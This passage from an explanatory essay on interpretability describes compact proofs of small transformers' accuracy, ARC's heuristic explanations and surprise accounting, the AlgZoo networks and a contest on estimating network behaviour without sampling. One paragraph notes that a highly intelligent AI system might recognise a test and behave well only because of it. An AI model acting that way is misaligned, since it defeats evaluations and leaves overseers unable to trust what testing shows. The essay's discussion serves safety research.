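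A small example shows how much this can lose. Suppose two parts of a network add to the score of the right answer, and both depend on the same number y. When y is 0, the first part adds 10 and the second adds 0. When y is 1, the amounts are swapped, so the total is always 10. If a proof takes the worst case for each part separately, it gets 0 for both and guarantees a total of only 0, because it combines values that never occur together on a real input. Moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before looking for the worst case avoids this. It restores the full 10 in the example, and in the transformers it raised the shortest proof's guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

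Errors also compound when one operation follows another. The attention scores in these transformers come from multiplying several matrices together. The product is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. But if the researchers simplify each matrix before multiplying, they have to allow for the worst way the separate errors might combine. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless.

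Real errors mostly cancel, so their total is smaller than the worst case. If 100 independent errors are each +1 or −1, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it can rule out that they all have the same sign. If the estimate is ten times too large at each of ten layers, the overestimates could multiply to a factor of ten billion. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, a researcher could be right about a large network's algorithm and still be unable to prove anything useful from it.

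### What a short proof shows about the algorithm

Each of these proofs concludes with a statement about accuracy and uses the algorithm only to reach it. But the theorem holds for any weights, so running the same program on a network that worked differently would still give a valid guarantee, though probably a poor one. A good guarantee from a short proof is therefore evidence that the network has the structure the proof relies on. Consistent with this, some of the short proofs gave better guarantees for networks whose attention was closer to the single simple pattern.

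The evidence is strongest for the least detailed claims. The 95.3% guarantee uses only part of the interpretation, while the proof that uses all of it guarantees 70.2%. This proof doesn't rule out the interpretation failing on almost 30% of inputs. Brute-force testing shows that the network gets nearly all of those inputs right too, but it doesn't show that the network uses the same algorithm on them.

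Proofs can also help to choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine the elements of a finite group, a generalisation of modular addition. Its main example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The paper's explanation led to a proof that took about a third as long as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Explanations from earlier papers produced no useful guarantee. Although the saving is modest, the result favours the new explanation over the earlier ones.

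### Rounding in the proofs

Gross and colleagues say openly that their proofs leave a gap between real numbers and floating point. Their theorem is about a network that computes with real numbers, but they run the program that produces the guarantee b in floating point. To cover the network that actually runs, they would need two more numbers:

- ε, a limit on how far rounding can shift the result of the program
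- ε′, a limit on how far rounding can shift the network's accuracy

The deployed network's accuracy would then be at least

b − ε − ε′

They leave both limits to future work and expect existing methods to supply them. That is probably reasonable for such small networks, although Szász and colleagues' results on verifiers show that the methods need to cover the environment where the network will run.

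Accuracy is the share of inputs that the network gets right, so the limit on accuracy, ε′, depends both on the size of the rounding errors and on how many inputs have two answers with nearly equal scores.

Brute force is an exception because it runs the deployed network itself. If a researcher checks all 16,777,216 inputs on one machine, the result holds for that machine, as long as the machine always rounds and orders its additions the same way. Brute force is therefore the only proof that covers a deployed network without further work, but it reveals nothing about the algorithm.

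### Explanations that are not proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to the digits of π. About a tenth of the digits should be zeros, because nothing seems to favour one digit over another, but the absence of a pattern is very hard to prove.

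A *heuristic explanation* assumes there is no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. It gives a best estimate instead of a guarantee, and people have to revise it if they find a pattern it missed. For the networks that find the largest number, a draft heuristic explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

Without the discipline of proof, there has to be another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC proposes *surprise accounting*, which measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss:

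total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts how often the explanation relies on something that could easily have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. Two trees of AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some wires, each reduce the same eight inputs to one value, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. The table shows how the total falls as the explanation improves.

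| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.2 | 107.2 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two trees also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 bits |
| Wherever one tree has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 answers is as surprising as a coin toss. Noticing that the final gate is an OR makes each answer less surprising, because an OR gate outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. The last row explains every answer, because the patterns together make the second tree the exact opposite of the first, so one of the two trees is always true.

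The number of bits saved depends on the size of the circuit. For a circuit of this design with n inputs, the full explanation takes 3n − 1 bits, while listing the answers takes 2^n. With eight inputs, the explanation takes 23 bits and the list takes 256. With two inputs, the explanation takes 5 bits and the list takes 4, so the list is the better explanation. Surprise accounting thus gives a principled way to decide when a lookup table is good enough, which matters for networks that memorise facts.

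The method also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. Training selects a network's weights from a vast number of possibilities, and the amount of selection, like surprise, can in principle be measured in bits. ARC argues that if the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. In practice, estimating both quantities requires judgement, because someone has to decide which features of a network could easily have been otherwise, and nobody can read the amount of selection directly from the weights.

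### AlgZoo

In January 2026 ARC published a set of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, small enough that full understanding might seem easy. ARC's *AlgZoo* discusses three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each is a recurrent network, which reads one number at a time and updates a short list of activations h:

new h = ReLU(A·h + B·x)

where x is the latest number and A and B are tables of weights. After the last number, a third table turns h into a score for each position.

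The smallest network has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC shows how it works using a version with hand-picked weights. After this version reads both numbers, one unit holds max(0, x1 − x0) and the other holds max(0, x0 − x1). For the numbers 3 and 5, the units hold 2 and 0, and the network chooses the first position. For 5 and 3, they hold 0 and 2, and it chooses the second.

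The trained network does almost the same, but the two coefficients it should use to compute a difference agree only to about one part in 2^11. From this, ARC calculates an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by random testing would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation uses about 40 bits, 22 of them for the near-equality of the coefficients. Training plausibly applied that much selection, so ARC counts this network as fully understood.

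This result concerns the ideal network, and the match with the measured rate suggests that it also holds in the arithmetic ARC used. It might not hold in bfloat16, where rounding can change a weight by up to one part in 256, eight times the mismatch that causes the trained network's errors. Rounding would not change the hand-picked weights, which are all 1 or −1.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every case separately, and roughly matched the efficiency of random tests. It says it "more-or-less" understands this network fully. The researchers also used what they learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

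ARC could not fully explain the third network, which has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 units do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others combine such values into the maximum of all the numbers except one, which is the second-largest number when the one left out is the largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 units, and they could not match most of the trained network's units to it.

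This interpretation names variables, locates them and yields a working algorithm, so many papers would present it as successful. It is incomplete by ARC's standard because nobody could use it to estimate the trained network's accuracy. ARC therefore posed the challenge of finding a method that estimates the accuracy from the weights at least as well as random tests do with the same amount of computation.

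Some readers took it up, including Keane, who sorted the units into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons" and found that the network becomes a sequence of linear steps once one knows which units are active at each moment. This simplification is promising, but Keane acknowledged that there was more to understand. When ARC announced a related contest in May 2026, it still described estimating the behaviour of trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

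### Explanations that people may not understand

ARC has moved away from seeking the kind of algorithm that most interpretability researchers want to find. ARC's *Competing with sampling* envisages explanations that are written in a formal language and may be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read. A computer program would use the explanation to estimate how the network behaves. By this standard, researchers could fully explain a network without being able to state its algorithm. The explanation would satisfy someone who wants assurance about the network's behaviour, but it would not show a person how the network works.

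A long explanation could simply contain the answer, much as a flexible alignment map can contain the algorithm. ARC therefore requires one explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions about a network, too many for it to list the answers. ARC also requires the estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning that they follow from the network's structure and don't extrapolate from examples, but it has no formal definition of this term.

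Such estimates are useful in practice because random tests miss rare events. If a network does something dangerous only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, the combined probability is 10^−18, and no feasible number of tests would reveal the behaviour. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them. ARC adds that a highly intelligent system might recognise a test and behave well only for that reason.

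So far the method works best on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with random weights. They track the averages of the activations, how the activations vary together, and further statistics up to some order K from one layer to the next, without running inputs through the network. With 256 units per layer, their best versions were about 1,000 times more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

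ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd then ran a contest, open to any method, to improve on this. In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units, and sampling won fairly clearly. One team reported in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that its sampling method scored 23 times better than its analytic one. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), describes a new mechanistic estimator that had 77% less error than a version of Wu and colleagues' method. It still had about eight times the error of a method that ran the network on carefully chosen inputs.

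The second phase used wider and shallower networks, with 1,024 units per layer and 16 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. There, an estimator that used no samples did well enough to put 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, in about tenth place. This fits the theory. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to

(L/n)^K

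where L is the number of layers and n the number of units in each. Between the two phases L/n fell from 1/8 to 1/64, which for K = 3 lowers the limit by a factor of 512.

These results provide little evidence about learned algorithms, because random weights contain none. ARC is betting that researchers can start from a random network, where the assumption of no structure is correct, and update the explanation as training adds structure. ARC thinks building the explanation should take no more computation than training the network. This approach would need access to the training run, which Wu and colleagues think is probably necessary because they expect to need the training history to identify the structure that training put into the weights.
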